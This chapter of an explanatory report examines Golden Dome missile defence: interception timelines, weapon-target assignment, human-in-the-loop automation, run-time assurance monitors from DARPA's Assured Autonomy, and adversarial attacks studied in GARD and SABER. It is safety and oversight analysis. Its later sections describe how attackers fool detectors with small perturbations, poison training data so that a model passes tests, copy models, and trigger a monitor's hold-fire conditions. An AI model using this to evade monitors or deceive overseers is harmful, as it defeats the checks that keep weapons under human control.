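The American Physical Society calculated the timing for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18. The table lists times from launch and the number of interceptors the defence would need in orbit to always have one within reach of a single missile.

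| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines stop | 289 s | about 170 s |
| Latest useful interception | 285 s | 165 s |
| Sensors detect the launch | 45 s | 30 s |
| Computer has a firing solution | 65 s | 45 s |
| Left for the decision and the interceptor's flight | 220 s | 120 s |
| Interceptors needed if they fire at once | 400 | 1,600 |
| Interceptors needed with 30 s to decide | 500 | 3,600 |

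These assumptions are favourable because they leave out Alaska and the northern parts of the mainland, and because they allow for no interceptor failures. Protecting Alaska from the Hwasong-18 would take away another 20 seconds.

A 30-second delay matters so much because it shortens the interceptor's flight. In a flight of *t* seconds, an interceptor that accelerates steadily to a speed *v* over a time *T* covers a distance of *v* × (*t* − *T*/2). The study assumes a speed of 4 kilometres per second and an acceleration of 10 g, which makes *T* about 41 seconds. Against the Hwasong-18, an interceptor launched at once has 120 seconds and covers about 400 kilometres, while one launched 30 seconds later covers about 280. The delay cuts the area within reach by about half, so the defence needs about twice as many interceptors. The study's fuller model gives 2.25 times as many.

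Against ten Hwasong-18s launched together, the requirement rises from 16,000 interceptors to 36,000, or by about 670 for each second of decision time. If the American Physical Society's model is right, CBO's 7,800 interceptors would be too few for ten such missiles even with automatic firing, though CBO may have assumed faster interceptors or different orbits.

Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired that study, describes an even tighter case in *The "Golden Dome"* (2026). A missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds. The defence could not fire before 45 seconds, and would usually need at least 30 more to establish that the rocket was an intercontinental missile on an attack path. That leaves 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight, and Russia could shorten the burn further.

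The American Physical Society counts every further check as part of those 30 seconds, including whether the launch is a trick, what type of missile it is and whether the defence itself is working properly. If the sensors need another 15 seconds to determine the missile's path and the display lags by five, the officer has ten seconds left, too little time to brief the president. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded that even for boost-phase interceptors on land or at sea, the commander on the spot would need advance authority to fire as soon as a missile was detected. The Pentagon also used defence against a missile attack as its hypothetical in its contract dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

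Better sensors and machine learning might produce a firing solution sooner, though the American Physical Society says nobody has quantified the gain. If they saved ten seconds, the officer could have that time to decide. But the programme will be under heavy pressure to cut costs, and it could instead use the faster response to buy thousands fewer interceptors.

Time for human decisions is short mainly in the boost phase. Operators of the interceptors in Alaska and California have many minutes, enough for a person to approve the shots. The weapons that the Pentagon plans to connect by 2028 therefore leave more time for human decisions than the ones it wants to put in orbit later.

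### Which interceptor takes which missile

When several missiles are in flight, the software also has to share out the interceptors. Mathematicians call this weapon-target assignment. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state it as choosing the assignment that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

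*V*ⱼ is the value assigned to stopping missile *j*, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the chance that interceptor *i* destroys it. *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the software sends that interceptor at that missile and 0 otherwise. The product is the chance that a missile survives all the interceptors sent at it, so the sum is the expected loss.

Suppose missile A threatens a loss of 10 and missile B a loss of 4, and each of three interceptors has a 50% chance of hitting its target. Firing all three at A leaves an expected loss of 10 × 0.125 + 4 = 5.25. Firing two at A and one at B leaves 10 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.5 = 4.5, the lowest possible.

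If an officer blocks one of the shots at A because that interceptor would pass too close to a crewed spacecraft, the other two shots would leave an expected loss of 7. Moving the interceptor meant for B to A as well would reduce the expected loss to 6.5. Because blocking one shot can change the right decision about another, an officer who approves shots one by one cannot judge any of them properly without seeing the whole plan.

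The number of possible plans grows very quickly as interceptors and missiles are added. Ten of each allow ten billion assignments. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) calls exact methods impractical at large scale for this reason. Pytlak and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that the basic formulation takes tens of minutes with 200 weapons and 200 targets, but that recent methods can handle more than 10,000 of each when all the targets are known at the start.

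In a real attack, new missiles keep appearing. The method that Pytlak and colleagues propose plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again with the latest information. This is a sensible way to compute a defence, but it is awkward for an officer because the plan may change while he or she is still reading it.

As an attack grows, it becomes impossible for a person to approve each shot long before the calculations become infeasible. With 30 seconds to decide, one officer has three seconds per missile if there are ten missiles, and a tenth of a second if there are 300. Ten officers could each take one of ten missiles, but their decisions would depend on one another and they would all rely on the same sensors. In 30 seconds, a person could still decide whether the country is under attack and whether the system may defend it.

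People also influence the defence by setting the values in the formula. They must set *V* for a city, a missile field and the seat of government, and those numbers determine what the software leaves undefended when interceptors run short. This is a political choice that people can make months in advance.

### Who changes the setting

At a conference on 14 September 2026, Guetlein said that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and that the military can automate more of it as the threat accelerates. His position is more cautious than that of Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon technology official, who thinks the command system must be fully autonomous, according to *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025).

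Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support the programme, object to Guetlein's account in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*. They agree that no chain of command can handle thousands of tracks in time, but complain that he describes "a slider without deciding who moves it". Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated and on what evidence, which engagements the machine may then take on by itself, which it must refuse, and what it does with a track that might be either a launch or debris. An enemy who learned what moves the slider could move it on purpose, for instance by firing cheap rockets to trigger automatic mode and use up the interceptors.

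A surprise attack makes this harder because it would come while the system was still on its peacetime setting, and changing the setting takes time that the orbital interceptors don't have. A decapitation attack, one of the two kinds of attack that Guetlein puts first, would also target the people with the authority to change it. Either the orbital layer would have to stay automatic all the time, or software would have to change the setting, in which case the peacetime promise of a human in the loop would not hold for that layer during an attack.

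Changing modes can itself cause errors. In 2003, a Patriot director ordered launchers to ready without realising that the system, in automatic mode, would then fire a missile. Golden Dome would have more modes than Patriot and more weapons, run by several military services. It would switch between modes when its operators were under the most stress.

Gopalaswamy and Dant see rules written and rehearsed beforehand as a form of human control, and want them for the orbital layer long before anyone needs them. A rule might allow automatic fire only if two kinds of sensor detect the launch, the rocket is heading towards the United States and no country has announced a space launch from that site. It might also forbid any automatic shot at a rocket rising from Russia or China, which would leave those missiles to later layers. The people who write such rules can take months, consult lawyers and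 test their ideas on one another, whereas the officers on the Vincennes had only minutes before they shot down an airliner.

This reply is convincing only as far as the rules fit what happens. People also wrote in advance Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, and a British Tornado jet met them. Rehearsal should reveal such cases, and Golden Dome could rehearse on real rockets without firing, by recording what it would have done at every space launch and missile test in the world. If there were 300 of these a year, a year without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1 in 100 launches. That could still mean up to three mistaken firings a year.

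Gopalaswamy and Dant also claim that the government has bought sensors and is buying weapons but "has not yet bought the decision", since no public contract covers the rules that connect the two. The lack of a public contract is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the programme is so secretive and has command software under test. But it does mean that nobody outside the programme can check whether the rules exist.

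Directive 3000.09 may provide a check by requiring senior review before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives it. An orbital interceptor that fires by itself over Asia to protect a US city does not seem to fit any of the directive's exemptions. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system could later spread to US forces overseas, a change the review might miss. Rules suited to missiles over the Pacific would then need rewriting for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

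### Iron Dome and Israel's sirens

Golden Dome was originally named after Iron Dome, which defends against short-range rockets carrying conventional explosives. Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land, so it can ignore those heading for open ground. This amounts to a refusal rule of the kind Gopalaswamy and Dant want, and it works because a rocket follows a predictable curve once its motor has burned out.

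An orbital interceptor would have to fire while the missile's engines were still running. The missile can change direction until they stop, and the American Physical Society notes that the defence generally does not know the target in advance. A missile that starts towards New England might turn towards Alaska. The software therefore cannot decide which missiles to ignore in the way Iron Dome does.

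The two systems must also meet different standards. A defence that stops nine rockets in ten saves many lives. But if a shield had a 90% chance of stopping each nuclear missile, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten got through would be 65% (1 − 0.9^10).

Israel automates its public warnings further. When radar detects a launch, the Home Front Command, the military's civil-defence branch, can warn people within seconds without human involvement. Gopalaswamy and Dant offer this as a model for Golden Dome because Israel wrote the rules in advance and has tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports writing rules in advance, but Golden Dome has no comparable experience to learn from, and the Israeli example covers only warnings, not the firing of weapons.

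### What a false alarm costs

A false siren sends people to shelters for a few minutes. The main danger is that people will ignore sirens after too many false alarms, so it makes sense to sound one even when the threat is doubtful. Firing an interceptor by mistake over one's own territory does more harm, because it uses up a weapon, drops debris and may hit a friendly aircraft. But the harm stays mostly within the country that made the mistake, and its government can investigate and apologise.

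A mistaken shot from orbit would involve other nuclear powers. The American Physical Society points out that interceptors would have to meet many North Korean missiles over China, hundreds of kilometres inside its borders. The defence might launch dozens of interceptors, and those that missed would come down in China or Russia. The interceptors could also destroy satellites, possibly including those in the highest orbits. Officers in Beijing or Moscow who saw interceptors fire without warning might take it for an attack on the satellites they rely on to detect a nuclear strike.

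A rough calculation shows how much depends on that reaction. Firing saves lives on balance when *P* × *s* × *L* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *C*, where *P* is the probability that an alarm is real, *s* is the chance that firing stops the missile, *L* is the number of deaths if it lands and *C* is the expected number of deaths from a mistaken firing. The American Physical Society estimates that one warhead over a major city could kill a million people. This calculation assumes that *s* is one half and that a nuclear war would kill 100 million.

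| Chance that a mistaken firing leads to nuclear war | Expected deaths, *C* | Fire only if *P* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 67% |

Nobody knows which row is right. Engineers can improve the software's estimate of *P*, but the score at which the software should fire also depends on how a foreign government would react, and engineers can't learn that from missile data.

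This complicates the idea of automating more as the threat grows. Firing sooner makes more sense in a crisis because an alarm is more likely to be real, but a frightened opponent is also more likely to misread a mistake, which is a reason to wait. Advance agreements to notify other countries of launches, or a direct line to explain a misfire, would lower *C* and make automatic fire easier to justify.

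The orbital layer could also be set not to fire when a single launch looks ambiguous, leaving the warhead to the ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California. That would allow perhaps 20 minutes more, so a person could approve the shot, but the defence would then have to distinguish the warhead from any decoys. This rule would suit Golden Dome especially badly, because a single missile from North Korea is the kind of rogue attack the programme is supposed to stop first.

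## DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017. The programme paid universities and companies to find ways to show that systems with machine-learned components are safe. Its test cases were aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle, not weapons. But its researchers faced the same difficulty as Golden Dome's developers, who cannot stage enough realistic attacks to measure how often rare software errors occur.

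One approach at the time, especially for self-driving cars, was to compare a machine's accident rate with that of human drivers. DARPA (2017) considered this impractical on its own because it would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials but gives very little confidence about rare, disastrous events.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p* needs a clean record that a system with that failure rate would achieve at most 5% of the time:

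(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. The tester therefore needs roughly 3/*p* trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes 30,000 trials without a failure. At ten live firings a day, that is more than eight years. The earlier estimates of test numbers for Patriot and Golden Dome use the same rule.

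A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 4.7/*p*, or 47,000. Retraining is worse because, strictly, the count has to start again with each new version. A team that retrained every month and fired ten times a day would have about 300 trials of each version, which could show at most that it failed less than once in 100.

The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If one attack in a hundred comes at dusk, a representative set of 30,000 trials includes 300 at dusk. If the system passes all 300, the tester can conclude only that its failure rate at dusk is below 1 in 100. This uncertainty matters little while attacks at dusk remain rare, but an enemy who learnt of a weakness at dusk would attack then every time. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use.

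*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that makers of ordinary aircraft software have to show that it does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They trace each piece of code to a requirement and check that their tests have exercised all the code, rather than relying on counting failures. Neither check works for a neural network. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement, and a few tests can exercise the whole network without revealing what it will do with an unfamiliar picture.

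### Continual assurance

According to its official description, DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aims for "continual assurance" of systems with a learning-enabled component. Such a component, for example a neural network, gets its behaviour from training data rather than written rules. Engineers provide provisional evidence of safety while designing the system. Once it is in operation, monitors check whether the system and its surroundings still fit that evidence, and engineers update the evidence as either changes.

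Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes the tools that researchers there built for each stage. One tool proves that if a network's input stays within certain limits, its output does too. It could show, for instance, that no small change in brightness makes a network mislabel a particular picture. Another compares each new input with the training data and scores how far an operator can trust the output. The tools also help engineers write an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

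An assurance case can go out of date. For example, the claim that an aircraft will stay on the taxiway may depend on a test of its neural network that assumes a dry airfield in daylight. If the aircraft moves to a snowy airfield, the argument fails even though the software hasn't changed. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) proposed that people revise the argument between missions, while a computer keeps a running estimate of safety during each mission.

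They tried this on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Their model combined the camera image with the network's recent estimates to calculate the probability that the aircraft was within 2 metres of the centre line. If the data look unlike any the model has processed before, it sensibly spreads its probability evenly over all possible positions. But the model divides the runway into nine bands, and seven of them lie within 2 metres of the line. With no information about the aircraft's position, it would therefore give a probability of 7/9, or 78%, which an operator could easily find reassuring.

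### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a controller they cannot prove safe. It has four parts:

1. An untrusted controller, often a neural network, proposes an action.
2. A monitor measures the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
3. A switching rule determines whether the untrusted controller may continue.
4. If it may not, a simpler fallback that engineers have shown to be safe takes over.

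In *SOTER* (2018), which the programme partly funded, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues built such a system for a drone patrolling a city. The untrusted controller flies fast but sometimes overshoots. At fixed intervals, the monitor calculates everywhere the drone could reach within the next two intervals, whatever the controller does. If the drone could hit a building, a slower controller takes over until it is well clear, then the fast one resumes. A test route took 10 seconds with the fast controller alone, 24 with the slow one alone and 14 with both.

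One common switching rule simulates the untrusted controller a short way ahead and switches to the fallback if the controller would break a safety limit. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this rule does not guarantee safety, because by the time it switches, the fallback may be unable to prevent an accident.

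An aircraft rolling towards the end of a taxiway at 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. A monitor that predicts only one second ahead would brake 10 metres from the end, 15 metres too late. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the aircraft is still in what Miller and colleagues call the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback is certain to keep it safe. If the monitor and brakes take a second to react, the aircraft leaves the recoverable set 35 metres from the end.

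A system that starts in the recoverable set and always switches to the fallback before leaving it stays safe however badly the untrusted controller behaves. This is a much stronger guarantee than testing can provide. Engineers do not have to understand the neural network, and in principle they can retrain it without repeating the proof. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) is more cautious and recommends jointly checking detection errors, delays and the chance of recovery after a change to the controller, monitor or fallback.

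The guarantee also holds only if the sensors are accurate, the model of the machine's movement is right, the computer switches in time to a fallback that works, and the engineers have listed every danger. In Desai and colleagues' simulations, which covered 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres, a fallback took over and avoided a possible failure 109 times. There were also 34 crashes, and in each one the monitor had ordered the switch but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough. If the crashes were in addition to the 109 successes, the system failed in about a quarter of its emergencies. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system with guaranteed timing would prevent such crashes. Their simulated city also had no wind or moving obstacles, and they assumed that the drone's estimate of its position was accurate.

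Position data can fail too. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a safety filter can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera feed. A monitor therefore needs its own source of information. Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network.

### Keeping an aircraft on the taxiway

The programme's best-documented example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it points. An ordinary controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

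Nobody can prove that the network is right about every picture, because nobody can describe all possible pictures mathematically. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead worked out the minimum the network has to get right.

The researchers divided the distance into three bands (left, centre and right), each a little over 5 metres wide, and the angle into three ranges (left, straight and right). This gives nine possible estimates. With so few cases, a computer can explore everything the controller and the aircraft might do. The researchers first checked that the aircraft stayed safe when every estimate was correct. They then allowed any estimate, right or wrong, and searched for sequences that ended in an accident. They worked backwards from each accident and ruled out the estimates that made it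 unavoidable.

This leaves the weakest condition that keeps the aircraft safe, meaning one that rules out only networks that can cause an accident.

If the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, but the network wrongly estimates that it is pointing left, the controller turns right. The aircraft moves into the right-hand band, pointing right, and only a left turn is now safe. The controller will turn left if it receives one of three of the nine possible estimates: right band and pointing right, right band and straight, or centre and pointing right. The first is correct, and the other two are harmless mistakes. Any of the other six would take the aircraft off the taxiway or past 35 degrees.

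The condition can serve as a monitor that aborts the run if an estimate violates it. The aircraft may have no way to measure its true position except through the network, so the researchers also made a version that uses only the network's estimates. This version starts from a known position and follows the commands that the estimates produce. With nine possible estimates, it needs only seven internal states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 303 possible estimates, it needs 301 states, which a laptop computed in 82 seconds.

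A monitor like this is only as accurate as its model of how the aircraft moves. If ice or a gust of wind pushed the aircraft sideways, the monitor would keep checking estimates against the wrong position. A GPS receiver would help because it measures position independently.

To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images. It identified the aircraft's band correctly in 96% of images from the centre band, 60% from the right and 32% from the left. All its errors in the side bands placed the aircraft in the centre. If an aircraft spends 98% of its time in the centre, the network's average accuracy is about 95%, even though it is often wrong when the aircraft most needs correcting.

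Under the published probabilities, a run can also go wrong within two steps. When the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead, the controller wrongly turns right 29% of the time, almost always because the network estimates that the aircraft is pointing left. After that turn, the next estimate fails the monitor's condition 26% of the time. Including the rarer wrong turns to the left, the monitor would abort about one run in 13 within the first two steps. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the model moves the aircraft by a whole band after one wrong turn, while a real controller would have time to correct the turn.

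Over long runs, the probability of an intervention approaches 100% for both networks the researchers tried, though more slowly for the more accurate one. A small chance at each step adds up, as with Patriot's rare errors. The monitor keeps the aircraft safe, and the quality of the network determines how often the aircraft stops.

### The demonstrations

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that teams had tried similar ideas on real machines by January 2020. Boeing worked with several partners on a small aircraft that taxied by itself. When an obstacle appeared, the safety software steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers disturbed or covered the camera, the software detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

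Collins Aerospace led one of the teams, and Cofer's slides show that team's design. Three separate monitors estimate the distance from the centre line, using GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors. The software selects the most reliable estimate and commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down helps because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The aircraft in the braking example needs 25 metres to stop at 10 metres per second but about 6 metres at half that speed, so the software can wait longer before commanding a halt.

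The team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke errors. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. This is a fair test of distribution shift, although the team chose the shift and knew in advance that the network was poor.

On land, HRL Laboratories added its tools to a Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle. A learned component classified the points from a laser scanner as ground or not ground so that the vehicle could find obstacles. The team had proved some mathematical properties of this component, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour departed from the model used in the proof.

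Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map of the area. The learned components reduced the time and energy it needed and combined what would usually have been several missions into one. These results show better performance but give little evidence of how often the vehicle would fail.

DARPA's announcement does not include the number of runs or failures for any of the three demonstrations. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before the technology could be used in the real world, including better coverage of hazards and robustness to changes in the environment.

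The next phase moved to flight. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a neural network that steers an aircraft around another one and back to its route. The network learned by trial and error over about a million simulated encounters, then succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 further simulations. The team demonstrated it in 2021 on a Cessna Caravan near Moses Lake in Washington state.

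A failure rate of 2% is 200 times the 1 in 10,000 used in the example above, and Osipychev and colleagues say that the network needs a safety layer. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows the safety layer that Collins built. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The software predicts where both aircraft will go, checks whether they will stay far enough apart, and selects one of the routes. The team also ran the software with a deliberately defective network.

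The benefit of a backup depends on whether it works in the situations where the network fails, and the two failure rates alone don't show that. If the network fails in 2% of encounters and the backup independently fails in 1%, both fail in 2 of 10,000. But most of the network's failures occurred when the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable, and the backup would have had the same trouble.

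The Collins team also checked the network mathematically. They confirmed that it always turned away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as intended. But they also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, an unintended behaviour that could have taken a very long time to find by trial flights. The network was small, with eight numbers as input. Image networks, such as those needed to recognise drones on camera, are far larger, and Cofer writes that complex networks cannot yet meet the objectives for the most safety-critical aviation software.

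### From taxiways to fighters

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* records that the programme released its tools to researchers, planned to offer them through the Pentagon's AI centre, and helped establish a competition for software that verifies neural networks. The Pentagon's operational test office described the programme on its website in *DOT&E's Assured Autonomy (2022)*. None of this shows that a weapons programme has adopted the tools.

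Run-time assurance was already in use. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls it the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, and gives the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system as an example. That system contains no machine learning, and the untrusted controller it guards against is the human pilot. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it level and pulls up. It acts only after a human pilot would have acted, so it rarely disrupts a mission.

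In 2023, learned controllers from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in simulated air combat with safety pilots on board. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* quotes Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, calling it "a transformational moment". The flights showed that a learned controller could handle a fighter in demanding manoeuvres, but the safety pilots remained the last resort. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) had planned a hypothetical flight test with more safeguards. A neural network would fly in formation within limits set by run-time assurance, in daylight and on pre-planned routes, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

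In September 2024 the same aircraft tested Guardrails, a newer form of run-time assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with a fallback manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, instead of switching to it abruptly. The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from any limit, and the fallback gains influence as the aircraft approaches one.

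The test pilots tried to break the limits on altitude, acceleration and position. In 14 tests over five flights, the aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or the boundary of its permitted area. It did exceed the acceleration limit by fractions of a *g*, because its control surfaces responded in a more complicated way than in the model. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit.

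Fourteen successes alone would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 19%. The case for Guardrails rests mainly on the mathematics, and the flights are useful because they show where the mathematical assumptions were slightly wrong. The filter should also work with a learned controller, since it makes no assumptions about who or what gives the commands, but the flights tested it only with a human at the controls.

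Other recent research tries to make the filters less restrictive or extend what they protect. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such filters often judge safety by whether a fallback manoeuvre is still possible rather than whether the original plan is safe, so a safe plan may trigger an intervention. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) deals with systems that can observe only part of their situation, and notes earlier findings that a filter can interfere less when it has a better estimate of the situation. DARPA has meanwhile moved on to guarantees for newer kinds of AI in programmes such as AIQ and CLARA.

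### When stopping is not safe

A taxiing aircraft can stay safe by halting, and a fighter can do so by turning away from a boundary. But an air defence system must avoid both shooting down a friendly aircraft and letting an attack through, and holding fire prevents only the first. When an unidentified object is near and approaching fast, the recoverable set may be empty, because no action is certain to avoid both accidents.

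*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most work on run-time assurance focuses more on protecting the vehicle, for instance from collisions, than on whether it can still complete its mission. A car that stops safely but arrives late has still kept its passengers alive, whereas people may die if an air defence fails in its mission of protecting them.

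One possible fallback is to hand the decision to a person, but this works only if the handover comes early enough. In the earlier example of a single missile, a crew had 48 seconds to decide once the system had a track. The crew can use all of that time if the monitor flags a doubt immediately, but if it does so 50 seconds later, it is too late to launch. Against twenty drones, a person would have only about a second for each, so handing over the decision would hardly help.

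Another option is to leave the target to the next defence, as Golden Dome's orbital layer could do with an ambiguous launch. A ship could also hold back a long-range missile and rely on its Phalanx gun, but the gun is the ship's last defence.

Whether a monitor that blocks shots is worth having also depends on where the defence is. The outpost and the US base from the example about fast deployment could each have a monitor that blocks, for illustration, 90% of wrongful shots but also 10% of correct ones.

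| Per year | Outpost in a war zone | Base in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful shots without the monitor | 0.2 | 5 |
| Wrongful shots it prevents | 0.18 | 4.5 |
| Attacks stopped without the monitor | 2 | 0.005 |
| Extra attacks it lets through | 0.2 | 0.0005 |

At the US base, the monitor is worth having because it prevents thousands of wrongful shots for every attack it lets through. At the outpost, it prevents about one wrongful shot for every attack it lets through, so the choice depends on whether a typical attack would kill more people than a typical mistake. Lowering the monitor's false alarm rate would help the outpost far more than catching the few wrongful shots it still misses.

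Run-time assurance is especially suited to limits on a weapon's position, direction and time, because engineers can check these with simple instruments that don't depend on the neural network. It could keep an interceptor drone inside a permitted area, stop a gun from firing outside its sector, or end automatic fire after ten minutes. Such monitors could enforce the limits on time and area that Directive 3000.09 already requires.

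Identification is much harder to monitor than taxiing. GPS provides an independent check on the taxiing aircraft's network, but no comparable instrument measures whether a drone is hostile. IFF can only confirm that a drone is friendly. If engineers had a simple and reliable test for hostile drones, they would not need the neural network. A monitor can still detect that an image looks unfamiliar, but it must hold fire or pass the decision to somebody else.

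Covering the camera made the taxiing aircraft stop, which was the right response on an airfield. But attackers who learned what made a gun's monitor hold fire could create those conditions just before striking. Deliberate attacks on military AI later became the subject of another DARPA programme, SABER.

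## DARPA's SABER programme and attacks on military AI

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a DARPA programme that pays researchers to attack military AI systems in field exercises and measures how much harm the attacks do. DARPA announced the programme in *Future Program* (2025), a notice to contractors dated 29 January. SABER deals with changes in conditions that an opponent makes on purpose, whereas Assured Autonomy had dealt mostly with natural changes, such as a different time of day.

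### Why an accurate model can fail against an opponent

An opponent needs only one case in which a model is wrong, and can search for it. Suppose one picture in a billion fools a drone detector. A tester who tries a million random pictures has a 99.9% chance of finding none that do. But an attacker can use the model's responses to see which changes to a picture bring the model closer to a mistake, rather than searching at random.

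A toy model shows why a small change can be enough. It detects drones in a picture by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +1 or −1 and adding the results. If random noise shifts each pixel up or down by one unit, the shifts mostly cancel out and the total changes by about 100 (√10,000). If an attacker matches each shift to the sign of the weight, the total changes by 10,000. To a person, the two pictures look about equally grainy. Neural networks are more complicated, but many react to small changes in a similar way, so a model that works despite random noise may still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

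### Altered inputs, poisoned data and copied models

Some attacks alter what a sensor picks up. In an example from DARPA (2019), researchers altered a stop sign so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, described a sticker that might make software mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Such an attack on an air defence system could hide a hostile drone or make a friendly one look hostile.

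A person looking at the altered stop sign still sees a stop sign. An operator who checks the camera picture may therefore catch an attack that fools the software, which is a good reason to keep a person involved. But the operator needs time to look, and in the earlier example of twenty drones, the operator had only about a second for each.

Other attacks poison the training data, so that the model learns something false. The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a model that does badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges, so it would pass ordinary trials. Frequent retraining gives an attacker more chances to tamper with the data. It is less clear how likely such attacks are. *AutoDetect* (2025), which proposes a way to find poisoned images in military training data, leaves open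 whether poisoning is a realistic threat to military object detectors.

An attacker may also copy a model by stealing it or by reconstructing it from its responses. Copying does no direct harm, but it lets the attacker practise other attacks on the copy in private for as long as necessary. Weapons that fly over enemy territory are especially exposed, since the enemy may recover one with the model still on board.

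### GARD and the defences that did not last

DARPA had already worked on these attacks through GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme it launched in 2019 because existing defences protected only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aimed to find defences that work against broad categories of attack.

GARD's most durable products were testing tools, which DARPA (2021) released to the public. Armory is a virtual test bed in which researchers run a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing software library that GARD expanded. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study printed patterns that mislead object detectors. Google contributed "test dummies", defences with known flaws that evaluators can practise on.

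Google's dummies addressed a common problem, in which researchers believed that a defence worked against a whole range of attacks, then found that it failed when an attack changed slightly. The same has happened with language models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that attackers who could adapt to a defence have repeatedly broken ones that withstood a fixed set of attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises evaluations with fixed attacks for the same reason. Attackers can adapt because the defender has to commit to a design first, which they can then study.

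GARD was winding down by 2024. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for the programme's last year, and DARPA passed some of the tools to the Defense Department's chief AI office. Turek called the resulting defences "state-of-the-art", which compares them with other defences but gives a commander no estimate of how often an enemy could fool a particular vehicle in the field.

### What SABER is trying to find out

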